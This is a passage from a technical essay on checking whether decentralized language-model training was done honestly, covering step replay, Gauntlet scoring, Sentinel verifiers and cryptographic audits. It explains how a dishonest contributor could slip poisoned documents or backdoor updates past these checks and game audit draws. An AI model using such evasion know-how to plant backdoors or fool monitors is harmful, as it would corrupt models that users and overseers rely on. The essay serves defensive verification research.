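Checkers can reduce this risk by running individual RepOps operations on random inputs and comparing the results with those from ordinary software, which should match except for rounding differences. This would expose a crude manipulation but could miss one that occurs only for rare inputs.

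A second library, written independently from a complete public specification, would be stronger evidence, but the paper's description is not precise enough to write one from. For example, when the number of nodes is not a power of two, the described procedure begins with the group at the lowest level. The paper calls this group the largest, but under its own numbering it is the smallest. The order makes no difference with six nodes, because only two groups remain, but it could change the result with seven.

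Gensyn also has a commercial interest in showing that its software works. In Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the project describes a market where AI models running on its reproducible software settle the outcomes, and part of the trading fees goes toward buying back its token. Independent replays would therefore be stronger evidence than further tests by the company.

Gensyn trained Open-1B in a single Google Cloud cluster, where 48 identical chips combined their gradients after every step, so it was not a decentralized run. RepOps was designed for the mixed hardware of a decentralized run, but it would slow contributors down. If the single-node slowdown factor of 6.8 applied to Covenant-72B, the 20-minute training window would grow to more than two hours, and the 91-day run would take about 20 months. The factor might be smaller for a model with larger matrices, but Gensyn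 has not yet tested RepOps in a training run of that size.

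## Replaying one contributor's work

Reproducible arithmetic lets a checker get the same bits as a contributor if both start from the same inputs. For Open-1B, one organizer ran all the machines and saved those inputs. In a run like Covenant-72B, some of the inputs exist only on the contributor's machines.

### What the contributor would have to publish

To recompute one update, a checker needs:

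- the shared weights at the start of the round, which log replay supplies
- the tokenized text, in the exact order in which the contributor used it
- every random seed
- AdamW's two running averages at the start of the round
- the error-feedback buffer at the start of the round
- the code, including the contributor's own changes and settings
- the number format and the arrangement of the chips, since both affect rounding

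Most of the items that only the contributor has are small. A round's 11.8 million tokens take up about 47 megabytes at four bytes each, and the code and seeds take up even less. But the two averages and the buffer each hold one number per weight, so each is as large as the model.

### Why one round can't be checked alone

The averages and the buffer carry over from one round to the next. Lidin and colleagues write that the software saves memory by moving the buffer off the graphics chips during local training and swapping it with the averages when it compresses an update.

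Old gradients fade from AdamW's averages fairly quickly. With Covenant-72B's settings, AdamW multiplies its old average of gradients by 0.9 at every step and its old average of squared gradients by 0.95. After a round of 30 steps, values from before the round carry about 4% of the weight in the first average and 21% in the second.

The buffer retains information for longer. An unsent value shrinks by only 5% per round, so about half of it is left after 14 rounds.

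Suppose a chunk has just two values, the contributor sends only the larger one, and there is no rounding:

| Round | New pseudo-gradient | Carried over from the buffer | Sum | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 and 0.0030 | 0 and 0 | 0.0040 and 0.0030 | First value, 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.0020 and 0.0010 | 0 and 0.00285 | 0.0020 and 0.00385 | Second value, 0.00385 |

A checker who repeats round 2's training perfectly but assumes an empty buffer expects the contributor to send 0.0020 for the first weight. Because the buffer was not empty, the honest contributor instead sent 0.00385 for the second weight. The public weights and text are therefore not enough to check even a single round.

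If the verifier asks for the buffer only afterwards, a dishonest contributor could justify any update. It would subtract the honest pseudo-gradient from the update it wanted to send, divide by 0.95 and present the result as its buffer. Contributors would therefore have to publish a hash of their averages and buffer at the end of every round, before the next one begins.

With these hashes, a checker can load the state from the start of a round, repeat the round, and compare both the update and the new state with the record. As with a single step of Open-1B, a match shows only that the round followed from that state. The contributor could have tampered with its buffer in an earlier round, so a complete check must start from the round in which the contributor joined, when the averages and the buffer would normally have been zero. The check must also include rounds in which the validator rejected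 the contributor's update, because the published formula subtracts from the buffer whatever the contributor sent, whether or not anyone merged it.

An organizer could shorten these chains by making all contributors reset their averages and buffers at fixed intervals, such as every hundred rounds. A checker could then reach any round in at most 33 hours on eight B200 chips by starting from the public weights at the last reset before it. But each reset would discard everything still unsent in the buffers, and Lidin and colleagues do not report how this would affect the model.

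### The cost for Covenant-72B

The following figures are calculated from the settings that Lidin and colleagues published, assuming 32-bit numbers and the same hardware as in the run. One unit is one contributor's work in one round.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per unit | 8 chips × 20 minutes | 2.7 GPU-hours |
| Number of units | 1.1 trillion tokens / 11.8 million | About 93,000 |
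| Computing time for all units | 93,000 × 2.7 GPU-hours | About 250,000 GPU-hours |
| Averages and buffer per unit | 3 × 291 GB | 873 GB |
| The same with the shared weights | 4 × 291 GB | 1.16 TB |
| Averages and buffers for all units | 93,000 × 873 GB | About 81 petabytes |

If we count from the average number of merged contributors instead, we get the 105,000 units mentioned earlier. Including the rejected updates raises the total to about 151,000 units and 400,000 GPU-hours.

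Replaying every contribution therefore takes at least as much computing as the original training. If the replay were slowed by a factor of 6.8, as Open-1B was on a single node, repeating the 250,000 GPU-hours of training would take 1.7 million GPU-hours.

Checking a few units takes a reasonable amount of computing time, but moving the state is slow. At the upload speed of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assume, sending 873 gigabytes takes nearly 18 hours, for a round that took 20 minutes. Running the checker's program on the contributor's machines would be faster, but then the checker would have to trust those machines.

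Even a full archive of these states would not have been enough for Covenant-72B. Contributors could change the code, and Lidin and colleagues do not describe any software that would make different machines produce identical bits.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B instead relied on Gauntlet, which tests what an update does to the model. The validator takes the shared weights $\theta$, applies a contributor's update $\Delta$ with a small step size *s*, and measures how much the loss *L* falls on a text sample *D*:

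$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - s\Delta, D)$$

If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. The validator only has to run the model on a little text, which takes much less compute than repeating 30 training steps.

Scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a contributor that always works the same way. The validator therefore compares only updates from the same round, and feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It also can't test every contributor in every round. In Gauntlet's first public run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights, the validators could compare only five contributors per round, while each merge used updates from 15. Most updates were therefore merged because of their contributors' earlier ratings.

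A contributor might try to earn a good score by copying someone else's update. To catch this, the validator assigns each contributor its own portion of text and computes the score twice, on a sample of the assigned text and on a random sample. An update should help most with the text that produced it. The validator keeps a running average of the outcomes:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

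Here $\gamma$ sets how slowly old outcomes fade. An honest contributor's $\mu$ rises above zero, while a copier's stays near zero because the sign is positive about as often as negative. The final score is $\mu$ times the rating, so the copier earns little.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of contributors. They must submit on time and in the right format, and they send two weights from each tensor so that the validator can estimate whether their copy of the model is up to date. Each failure reduces $\mu$ by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of its original value.

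### What kind of update could pass

Gauntlet rewards useful updates however contributors produce them, so two updates that lower the loss equally get the same score even if one came from the declared text and the other from a private collection. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor that processed twice the standard amount of text got a clearly higher rating. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the loss initially fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of text. Lidin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that contributors processed more text or improved their settings.

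The test on assigned text comes closer to checking origin, but it only shows that the training probably included that text. Suppose a contributor trains on all of its assigned text plus 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The poison would make up less than 4% of its text for the round. The update would still improve the model more on the assigned text than on random text, and neither sample would be likely to contain the trigger, so both tests would probably give normal results.

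The contributor could also skip the poisoned documents and add a small, calculated change to an honest update. This would pass too if the change hardly affected the model's behavior on ordinary text. The update would not need a top score, because the Covenant-72B run merged about 69% of submitted updates. An attacker with extra chips could make up for a slightly harmful change by training on more clean text.

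Such a backdoor might not survive compression and averaging with about sixteen other updates, but the attacker could try again in later rounds. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious contributors may escape detection, and that one bad update can get into the merge before the validator lowers its sender's score.

Gauntlet's method could be more useful after the release, if someone has kept the update log. Anyone with the log can recompute any update's score on text they choose. If a trigger becomes known, investigators can test which updates made the triggered behaviour more likely and look up who sent them. This would not require the contributors' averages or buffers.

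### When each contributor holds only part of the model

Each contributor to Covenant-72B held the whole model and therefore needed at least eight B200 chips. Pipeline parallelism lowers this requirement by dividing the layers into consecutive stages. A contributor at stage 3 receives activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) from stage 2, runs its own layers, and passes the results to stage 4. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients travel back through the stages. Usually several contributors hold copies of the same stage and process different text.

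This gives a dishonest contributor another way to interfere, because later stages build on whatever it sends them. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two simple attacks, in which a stage reverses the sign of its activations or sends random numbers in the backward pass. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an attacker who controlled one middle stage during fine-tuning planted a backdoor whose trigger word cut the model's rate of aligned answers from 80% to 6%.

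Replaying one stage takes less computing than replaying the whole model, but the checker needs everything the stage received from its neighbours. If Covenant AI had split its model into stages, each local step of 393,216 tokens would have sent 8,192 numbers per token across every boundary between stages. At 16 bits per number, this is 6.4 gigabytes in each direction, or about 390 gigabytes per boundary per round without compression. A checker without these records has to replay all the earlier stages too.

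Another solution is to have a second worker duplicate every calculation during training. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) estimate that this halves training speed, and they propose a statistical check that slows training less. They work at Pluralis Research, the company behind the Pluralis-8B training run.

### Watching the traffic between stages

Their system, Sentinel, places trusted verifiers between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it normally sees:

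$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average over all workers at that stage in step *t*. The verifier compares each worker's activations with $m_{t-1}$ using four measures, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It does the same for gradients, with a slightly faster-moving average. If any measure is far outside its usual range, the worker gets a violation mark.

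A worker is banned after five marks, or immediately for an extreme deviation. A worker can clear a mark with 100 clean steps in a row. When a verifier flags a worker, it also warns the verifiers further along the pipeline so that they do not blame honest workers who received bad data. In the backward pass, it sends the affected workers its stored average in place of the real gradient.

The team tested Sentinel mostly on a 600-million-weight model trained by 128 workers, and made at least a quarter of the workers at each stage malicious. The table shows selected results.

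| Attack and model size | Malicious workers caught | Share of flagged workers that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros, 0.6 billion weights | 100% | 100% |
| Gradients with reversed sign, 0.6 billion | 0% | None flagged correctly |
| Mixed attacks, 0.6 billion, three datasets | 87–92% | 82–92% |
| Noise added to activations, 1.2 billion | 0% | None flagged correctly |
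| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion | 69% | 95% |

The zeros attack ruined the model without Sentinel, giving a final loss of 11.76 instead of 3.82, but Sentinel kept the loss normal. The undetected gradient attacks did less damage, raising the loss to between 3.89 and 3.99. Sentinel also caught an attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average while drifting toward a different target, but that attack was not subtle, since it raised the loss to about 7.8 without a defense.

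The verifiers are cheap because they run on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues give cloud prices of $0.154 an hour for a verifier and $1.212 an hour for a worker that trains part of a model with 4 billion weights. Their test on a distributed cloud network used 32 verifiers for 128 workers. At that ratio, the verifiers would add about 3% to the bill.

Sentinel is a sensible way to keep a run from collapsing, but it provides little evidence about a released model. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can shift the result of training only slightly. This is reassuring about attacks that raise the loss, but a small shift may be enough to plant a backdoor, which can leave the loss almost unchanged. The team explicitly leaves backdoors to future work.

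Outsiders would also have to trust the organizer, who runs the verifiers. Sentinel assumes that all workers at the first and last stages are honest, that fewer than half are malicious at every other stage, and that there are no attackers during a warm-up period (1,000 steps in the main tests). Since the verifiers can replace gradients, a dishonest organizer could use them to alter the training. A public record would have to include every replacement.

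*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) proposes a check closer to Gauntlet. The coordinator records each piece of text's route through the workers and the resulting loss. Over many pieces, workers whose routes tend to end in a high loss become suspects. In a simulation with a highly simplified network, honest workers at the same stage as a cheater looked better than they should have. Outsiders could repeat the analysis if the coordinator published its records, but they would again only be looking for workers who raise the loss.

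### Models that nobody can download

Splitting a model can also ensure that no one has the complete weights. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, want contributors to earn money from the finished model, which would be difficult if any of them could copy it. A contributor who holds one stage at a time could still collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage.

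To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. As a simple example, stage 1 could double its last weight while stage 2 halves its first one. The model's output stays the same, but stage 1 from before the change no longer fits stage 2 from after it. The real method uses a random invertible matrix *T*. If *V* is the last weight matrix of one stage and *U* the first of the next, then

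$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

Both stages then delete *T*. To assemble a working model directly, an attacker would need all the stages within about three consecutive changes.

Long and colleagues, also at Pluralis Research, applied 10,000 such changes to two finished models with up to about a billion weights. At 32-bit precision, perplexity rose by less than 0.01. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made the models run about 3% slower. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time, and with the right kind of matrix the loss was practically the same as in normal training. When the team combined stages from different times, repairing the model by further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. The team ran all these tests as simulations on a single machine.

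### What outsiders could verify without the weights

Without a published file to compare with the run's last checkpoint, users would instead want to know whether the model answering their requests is the one the run produced, and whether its training followed the declared recipe.

Long and colleagues note that the code and data can still be public, so anyone could search the data for poisoned documents. Workers who hold copies of the same stage could also publish hashes of their weights and compare them, if their software gives identical bits. But each hash would cover only one stage and would change with every new matrix.

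Step replay conflicts with keeping the weights secret, because checkers who could download every stage as it was at one moment would have the complete model. The organizer could give each stage to a different auditor, who would need the stage's weights, its inputs and the deleted matrices. The public would then have to trust the auditors, who could rebuild the model by pooling what they had. Long and colleagues do not offer a solution and assume that some separate method verifies the contributors' work.

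Outsiders could still test the model by using it. Since the matrices should not affect the output, a finished model should give nearly the same probabilities for a fixed set of prompts before and after each change. A large difference would mean someone had altered the model or made a mistake. But this test would miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts contained the trigger, and outsiders could not run scanners that need the weights.

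Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model, which could help someone host a harmful service. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and that the network continuously publish test results.

The organizer may have a full copy after all. Dolatabadi and colleagues advise organizers to keep at least one trusted worker at every stage, so that training can continue when volunteers leave. An organizer that follows this advice controls every stage at once and can assemble the full model. It could then let an auditor examine the complete weights, but it could no longer claim that nobody has them.

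## How many steps must be checked, and who checks them

One H100 would need about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years, to replay all of Open-1B at the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single node. A single checker can therefore replay only a sample of the steps. How much a clean sample proves depends mainly on how many steps a dishonest organizer would have altered.

### The chance of hitting an altered step

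Suppose the organizer altered *k* steps, and a checker replays a randomly chosen share *p* of all steps, comparing exact bits. The checker misses any one altered step with probability 1 − *p*, and misses all *k* of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 1% and a single altered step, this is 1 − 0.99, or 1%. With 100 altered steps it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The last column of the table gives the share of steps a checker would have to replay for a 95% chance of success.

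| Altered steps | Chance of catching one with a 1% replay | Replay needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

The length of the run determines how much compute the checking takes, although it does not appear in the formula. Checking one percent of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, or about 810 steps, would take one H100 about 210 hours.

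This assumes that the checker can get the training state from just before each chosen step. Gensyn saved complete states only every 100 steps, so a checker without access to the states in between might draw whole stretches of 100 steps instead. Eight of the run's 810 stretches contain about as many steps as a 1% sample, but *k* now counts altered stretches. An organizer who puts 100 altered steps into one stretch has a 1% chance of being caught, compared with 63% if the checker draws single steps. Drawing single steps is therefore better if somebody can supply the missing states.

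### Why the draw must come after the commitments

An organizer who knows which steps a checker will replay can compute those steps honestly and alter others. The organizer must therefore publish the hashes before the steps are chosen, and the choice of steps must use randomness that did not exist when the hashes were published, such as the hash of a later blockchain block.

If the draw were computed only from the organizer's own hashes, the organizer could cheat by changing some irrelevant detail, seeing which steps the new hashes select, and repeating this until the draw missed every altered step. With 300 altered steps and 1% of steps replayed, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

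If the verifier reveals its draws in stages, the trainer may also learn when checking has ended. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier has selected, and deletes the rest. This reduces the trainer's storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier draws a fixed number of segments in total, a trainer who has seen all the draws knows that nobody will check the remainder of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

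A run like Covenant-72B would need this kind of immediate draw, because a contributor's optimizer averages and error-feedback buffer take up 873 gigabytes per round, and nobody could store them for every round. With an independent 1% draw after each round, contributors could delete the old state 99% of the time. Over the whole run, checkers would replay about 930 of the 93,000 units of work. This would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, before any slowdown from reproducible arithmetic, and require downloading about 810 terabytes of state.

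### Skipped work is easier to catch than a backdoor

Cheating to save money is only worthwhile if it skips a lot of work. Skipping a tenth of Open-1B's training would mean faking about 8,100 steps, and the chance that replaying a random 1% of the steps would miss all the fakes is less than one in $10^{35}$.

A much smaller sample would be enough. If a share *s* of the steps is fake and a checker replays *n* steps at random, the chance of replaying at least one fake step is $1-(1-s)^n$. With *s* = 10%, 29 replays give a 95% chance.

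A backdoor may need far fewer altered steps. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in their experiments, which would fill about 9% of one ordinary Open-1B step. If an organizer added one undeclared document to each of 250 steps, replaying 1% of the steps would catch the fraud 92% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if all 250 documents were in the same step. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents in the main experiment, so their result does not show that putting them all in one step works as well, but an organizer who edits the weights directly needs only one step.

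Checkers are more likely to catch tampering if they replay a larger share of the steps in some parts of a run, especially the end, because no later clean training can weaken a backdoor inserted there. Replaying the last 100 steps of Open-1B would take about 50 hours on one H100. The rest of the run still needs random checks, because some backdoors survive a great deal of clean training.

### Proof-of-learning and the trouble with tolerances

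The idea of replaying parts of a training log goes back to proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks whether each repeated segment ends close to the recorded weights.

According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier checks the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training proceeds in small updates. This is sensible against a forger who has to bridge a large gap between invented checkpoints, but poor against backdoors, because the attacker knows the rule in advance and can keep the harmful change small.

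Any tolerance in what counts as "close" also leaves room for forgery. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work in which forging a log that passed the check took less computation than honest training.

Exact comparison leaves no such margin. If a verifier replays a step, the recorded result must exactly match that of the declared computation, and a forger has no practical way to get that result without doing the computation. But exact comparison cannot detect forgery in steps that nobody replays. The verifier must also check that each segment starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the released model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks this check, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

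Their tests show how well sampling detects skipped training, and the drawback of allowing a tolerance. They trained three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, to classify particle collisions, tell cats from dogs, and compress images of handwritten digits. Some simulated cheaters stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with copies of their last checkpoint. The verifier replayed 10 segments of 50 steps from each run.

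| Share of the run skipped | Expected to pass 10 replays | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

The replays also caught every run in which the trainer flipped gradient signs or trained on corrupted labels, because these attacks affected every segment.

To measure the error in a segment, the verifier divides the distance between the replayed and recorded final weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. A perfect match scores 0, and a segment that the trainer never computed scores 1. Training the image classifier did not produce identical bits each time, so the verifier had to tolerate some error. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run used for calibration. One forged run passed because the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had computed 35 of the 50 steps,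 so the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The replay also wrongly rejected about 3% of the honestly trained image classifiers. With bitwise reproducible software, exact comparison would have avoided both mistakes.

SciCheck also compares gradient statistics with those from a reference run, which the verifier has to train in full. Verification therefore takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, although the 10 replays take less than 1.5 seconds and provide nearly all of the useful checking. Nguyen and colleagues point out that those replays would catch a backdoor confined to one segment only 1.5 to 12% of the time.

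### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

Sending full training states to outside checkers is slow. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid this by putting the checker's program on the trainer's machine. Their system, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. Before a training step, the program records hashes of the text and the optimizer's averages, as well as a short summary of the weights called a sketch.
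2. After the step, it records the new averages and weights in the same way.
3. It uses these records and a secret key to decide at random whether to replay the step. It does so for about 1% of steps.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared step again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The records together form a certificate that a verifier can check on an ordinary processor without repeating any training. The hashes of the text also let people check later whether the declared training text included a particular passage. The system measures the size of the compiled code to prevent a trainer from hiding undeclared text inside the training code.

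The sketch saves the time that hashing every weight after every step would take. For each row of weights $\theta$, the program computes

$$r = \theta Q$$

where *Q* is a fixed random matrix with fewer columns than rows, and then hashes the result. Suppose a row has three weights, and *Q* has a single column with the values 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Raising the first weight by 0.003 raises *r* by 0.002. To hide this, a cheater has to change another weight too, for example by lowering the second one by 0.003. In general, if *Q* has *l* columns, a hidden change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in the row.

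Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, removing and swapping training text. With 1% of steps replayed, it detected almost every attack that used enough text to count as effective poisoning in earlier studies. But they spread the altered text evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random sampling. In another test, they tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, using optimization to find the alterations. The sketch still detected every altered model they report.

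For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown is far smaller than for Open-1B, mainly because the replay runs on the same hardware as the training. Results don't have to match across different hardware, so the trainer can keep using fast standard software.

The guarantee Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker than the sampling formula suggests. In a replayed step, the program compares only the averages, the sketch and one randomly chosen weight. An attacker who edits the weights directly can leave the averages unchanged and choose changes that cancel out in the sketch. If the sketch had 20 columns, altering 21 weights could be enough, and a random draw from 2 billion weights would pick one of them about once in 100 million tries. Comparing all the weights in the replayed steps should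 close this gap, though it might take more memory.

The edits that the sketch missed hardly changed a model's output. But Liu and Sharma measured this on only six artificial inputs, which is little evidence about a deliberately hidden trigger.

They also allow only one registered attempt per run and count an abandoned run as a failure. This rule matters more than they suggest. They estimate that a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to get past a 1% check, but a cheater who alters only one step has a 99% chance of getting past it on the first attempt.

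The certificate's reliability depends entirely on the program that produces it. Liu and Sharma seal the program by scrambling its code and the secret keys inside it, and assume that the trainer can't alter, copy or imitate it. Some of the program's functions share a Python process with the trainer's code, behind protections that Liu and Sharma describe as best-effort. They asked an AI coding agent to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit.

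This is a large assumption for outsiders who distrust the organizer, because the organizer owns the machine and could spend months attacking the program. Liu and Sharma are using the system for a leaderboard, where researchers want credit for honest work. It seems better suited to that than to a valuable model whose organizer has a strong reason to cheat. In a decentralized run, every contributor would have to run the sealed program, and the replayed computation would have to include compression and the error-feedback buffer.

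### Dividing a full audit among volunteers

If a hundred people each replay their own random 1% of a run, the chance that at least one of them replays a particular altered step is 63%. Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to cover every step of Open-1B between them.

How much work this takes depends on how the volunteers divide it. Suppose each of them picks steps at random without looking at what others have done. Almost every pick is useful at first, but later ones increasingly land on steps that somebody has already checked. When only one of the *N* steps is left, it takes another *N* picks on average to find it. The expected total is about

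$$N(\ln N + 0.577)$$

If volunteers picked steps at random, checking all 80,957 steps of Open-1B's run would take about 960,000 replays. After the first 80,957 picks, about 30,000 steps would still be unchecked. Assigning each step to one volunteer would cover the whole run in 80,957 replays.

An assigned audit would take 21,000 hours on an H100, and a random one would take 250,000. Training took about 32,000 GPU-hours, so the assigned audit would take less computing time than the run, while the random one would take nearly eight times as much as the run.

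Assigning stretches of 100 steps is more practical than assigning single steps, because each stretch starts from a saved checkpoint. This would require only 810 assignments, most taking about 25 hours on an H100.

The organizer shouldn't choose which volunteer checks which stretch of the run, because it could give an altered stretch to a friend. A random number published after the volunteers have registered could determine the assignments instead. If a volunteer fails to report by a deadline, the next draw passes the stretch to someone else.

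### When an auditor reports falsely

A false alarm is the less serious kind of false report, because anyone can repeat the disputed step. If the hashes match, the alarm was wrong. The auditor may have been malicious, but a memory error or the wrong software version could also be the cause. Many false alarms could still overwhelm the people who investigate them, so it might help to require a deposit that auditors lose if they raise them repeatedly.

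A false report that everything matches is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look again. The correct hashes are already public, so a lazy volunteer could copy them and claim to have done the replay. To make this harder, the audit could require a value the organizer has not published, such as a hash of the gradient after a randomly chosen small batch. Several volunteers would replay the same stretch, commit to their answers and then reveal them together.

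Assigning each stretch to several volunteers also protects against those who secretly work for the organizer. If a fifth of volunteers do, and three randomly drawn volunteers replay each stretch, the chance that all three work for the organizer is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. With five, it falls to 0.03%. These figures no longer hold if the organizer can register thousands of fake volunteers, so some of the auditors should be universities, companies or people with a known identity and no connection to the organizer.

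### Finding the first disagreement by halving

Suppose an auditor retrains the whole model and gets a different final hash from the organizer's. An outsider then has to decide who is right without training the model a third time. Both sides started from the same weights, so there must be a first step where their records differ.

They can find it by repeated halving. They first compare hashes from the middle of the run. If these match, the first disagreement must be in the second half, and if they differ, it must be in the first. The two sides then compare hashes from the middle of that half, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B in which the records diverge at step 50,000, the search would begin like this:

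| Comparison | Step | Hashes | First disagreement lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,478 | Same | 40,478 and 80,957 |
| 2 | 60,717 | Different | 40,478 and 60,717 |
| 3 | 50,597 | Different | 40,478 and 50,597 |
| 4 | 45,537 | Same | 45,537 and 50,597 |

After at most 17 comparisons, only one step remains. The two sides agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. A referee replays this step and learns which side recorded it incorrectly.

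Srivastava and colleagues build their scheme around such a search, adapted from a method for settling disputes on blockchains. The trainer and the auditor each store their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, and they work down from the root to the first pair of hashes that differ. The referee can penalize the trainer for a false record or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who does not reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could avoid detection by not answering.

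Open-1B doesn't need a halving search because the organizer has published a hash for every step. The hashes take up only a few megabytes, and a program can scan them for the first difference. Halving is useful when the two sides have saved only some of their states.

### Verde's search within a step

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, also starts by looking for the first disputed step, but it compares many hashes at once instead of halving. If each side saves 20 checkpoints, the referee finds the first interval in which they disagree. Both sides then retrain that interval, save 20 checkpoints within it and compare again. For 80,957 steps, four such rounds are enough. Each side has to repeat the following share of its training:

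$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20^2}+\frac{1}{20^3}+\cdots \approx 5.3\%$$

With 100 checkpoints per round, this falls to about 1%, but the sides need five times as much storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, the weights alone take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

Even one step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute further. A training step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions. For each operation, both sides record its type, its connections to other operations, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation whose records differ and then handles one of three cases:

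- If the two sides disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the declared model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that it came from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operation whose output both sides accept.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs that one operation.

Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree containing all these records, so neither side can change its account of the step once the search reaches it.

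Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can divide the largest operations into smaller ones that need only tens of megabytes of memory. In their announcement of Verde, they suggest that the referee could be a smart contract or a jury of verifiers. A smart contract on Ethereum would take further work because Ethereum has no built-in support for the fractional numbers used in training.

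### What one honest party can guarantee

If at least one party to a Verde dispute is honest, the referee accepts that party's result, however many others are dishonest. Each dishonest party loses as soon as the referee examines the first operation on which it differs from the honest party.

If all the parties are dishonest but give different results, the referee accepts one of the wrong results. If they all give the same wrong result, there is no dispute to start the search. The method therefore needs an honest party that has repeated the training, which at least doubles the computation.

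In 2025, Arun and colleagues expected the total computing time, including reproducible arithmetic, to stay below ten times that of ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues later measured a slowdown for Open-1B on six nodes that would make two complete runs take about 10 to 13 times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large decentralized run in full. Dividing the audit lowers the cost to each auditor, but every stretch must then have an honest auditor. A dispute would start with one short stretch, or with one contributor's round. A round in Covenant-72B had 30 local steps, so repeatedly halving the round would find the disputed step in at most five comparisons. The referee could then use Verde's second search within that step.

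Arun and colleagues note that the parties should be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, which could happen if they all rent machines in the same data center. They also say that somebody has to pay for the computing and the time spent on disputes. Auditors paid only from cheaters' penalties would earn nothing when organizers are honest, and would eventually stop replaying anything. The organizer could instead put the money for an audit into a fund before the run begins, and someone independent could pay the auditors from it whether or not they find a fault.

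## Evidence that needs no replay by the verifier: cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and statistical tests

Auditors who replay training need the saved training states, compatible software and money for the computing. A trainer could make replay unnecessary by supplying a cryptographic proof of each step, or by training on chips that sign a record of what they computed. Without either, outsiders can look for statistical traces that the training text and the starting weights leave in a model.

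### What a proof of a training step shows

A cryptographic proof of a training step is a file that the trainer computes in addition to the step itself. It convinces a verifier that the trainer knows a training state with hash A and a batch of text from the dataset with hash D, and that the declared step turns them into a state with hash B. If any of this is false, the trainer has practically no chance of producing a file that passes the verifier's check.

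Such a proof is succinct if checking it takes much less work than the step. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights or the text. An open run publishes both, so its proofs only need to be succinct.

A well-known test for matrix multiplication, Freivalds' algorithm, shows how checking can be cheaper than computing. To test whether *C* = *AB*, the checker picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Suppose

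$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

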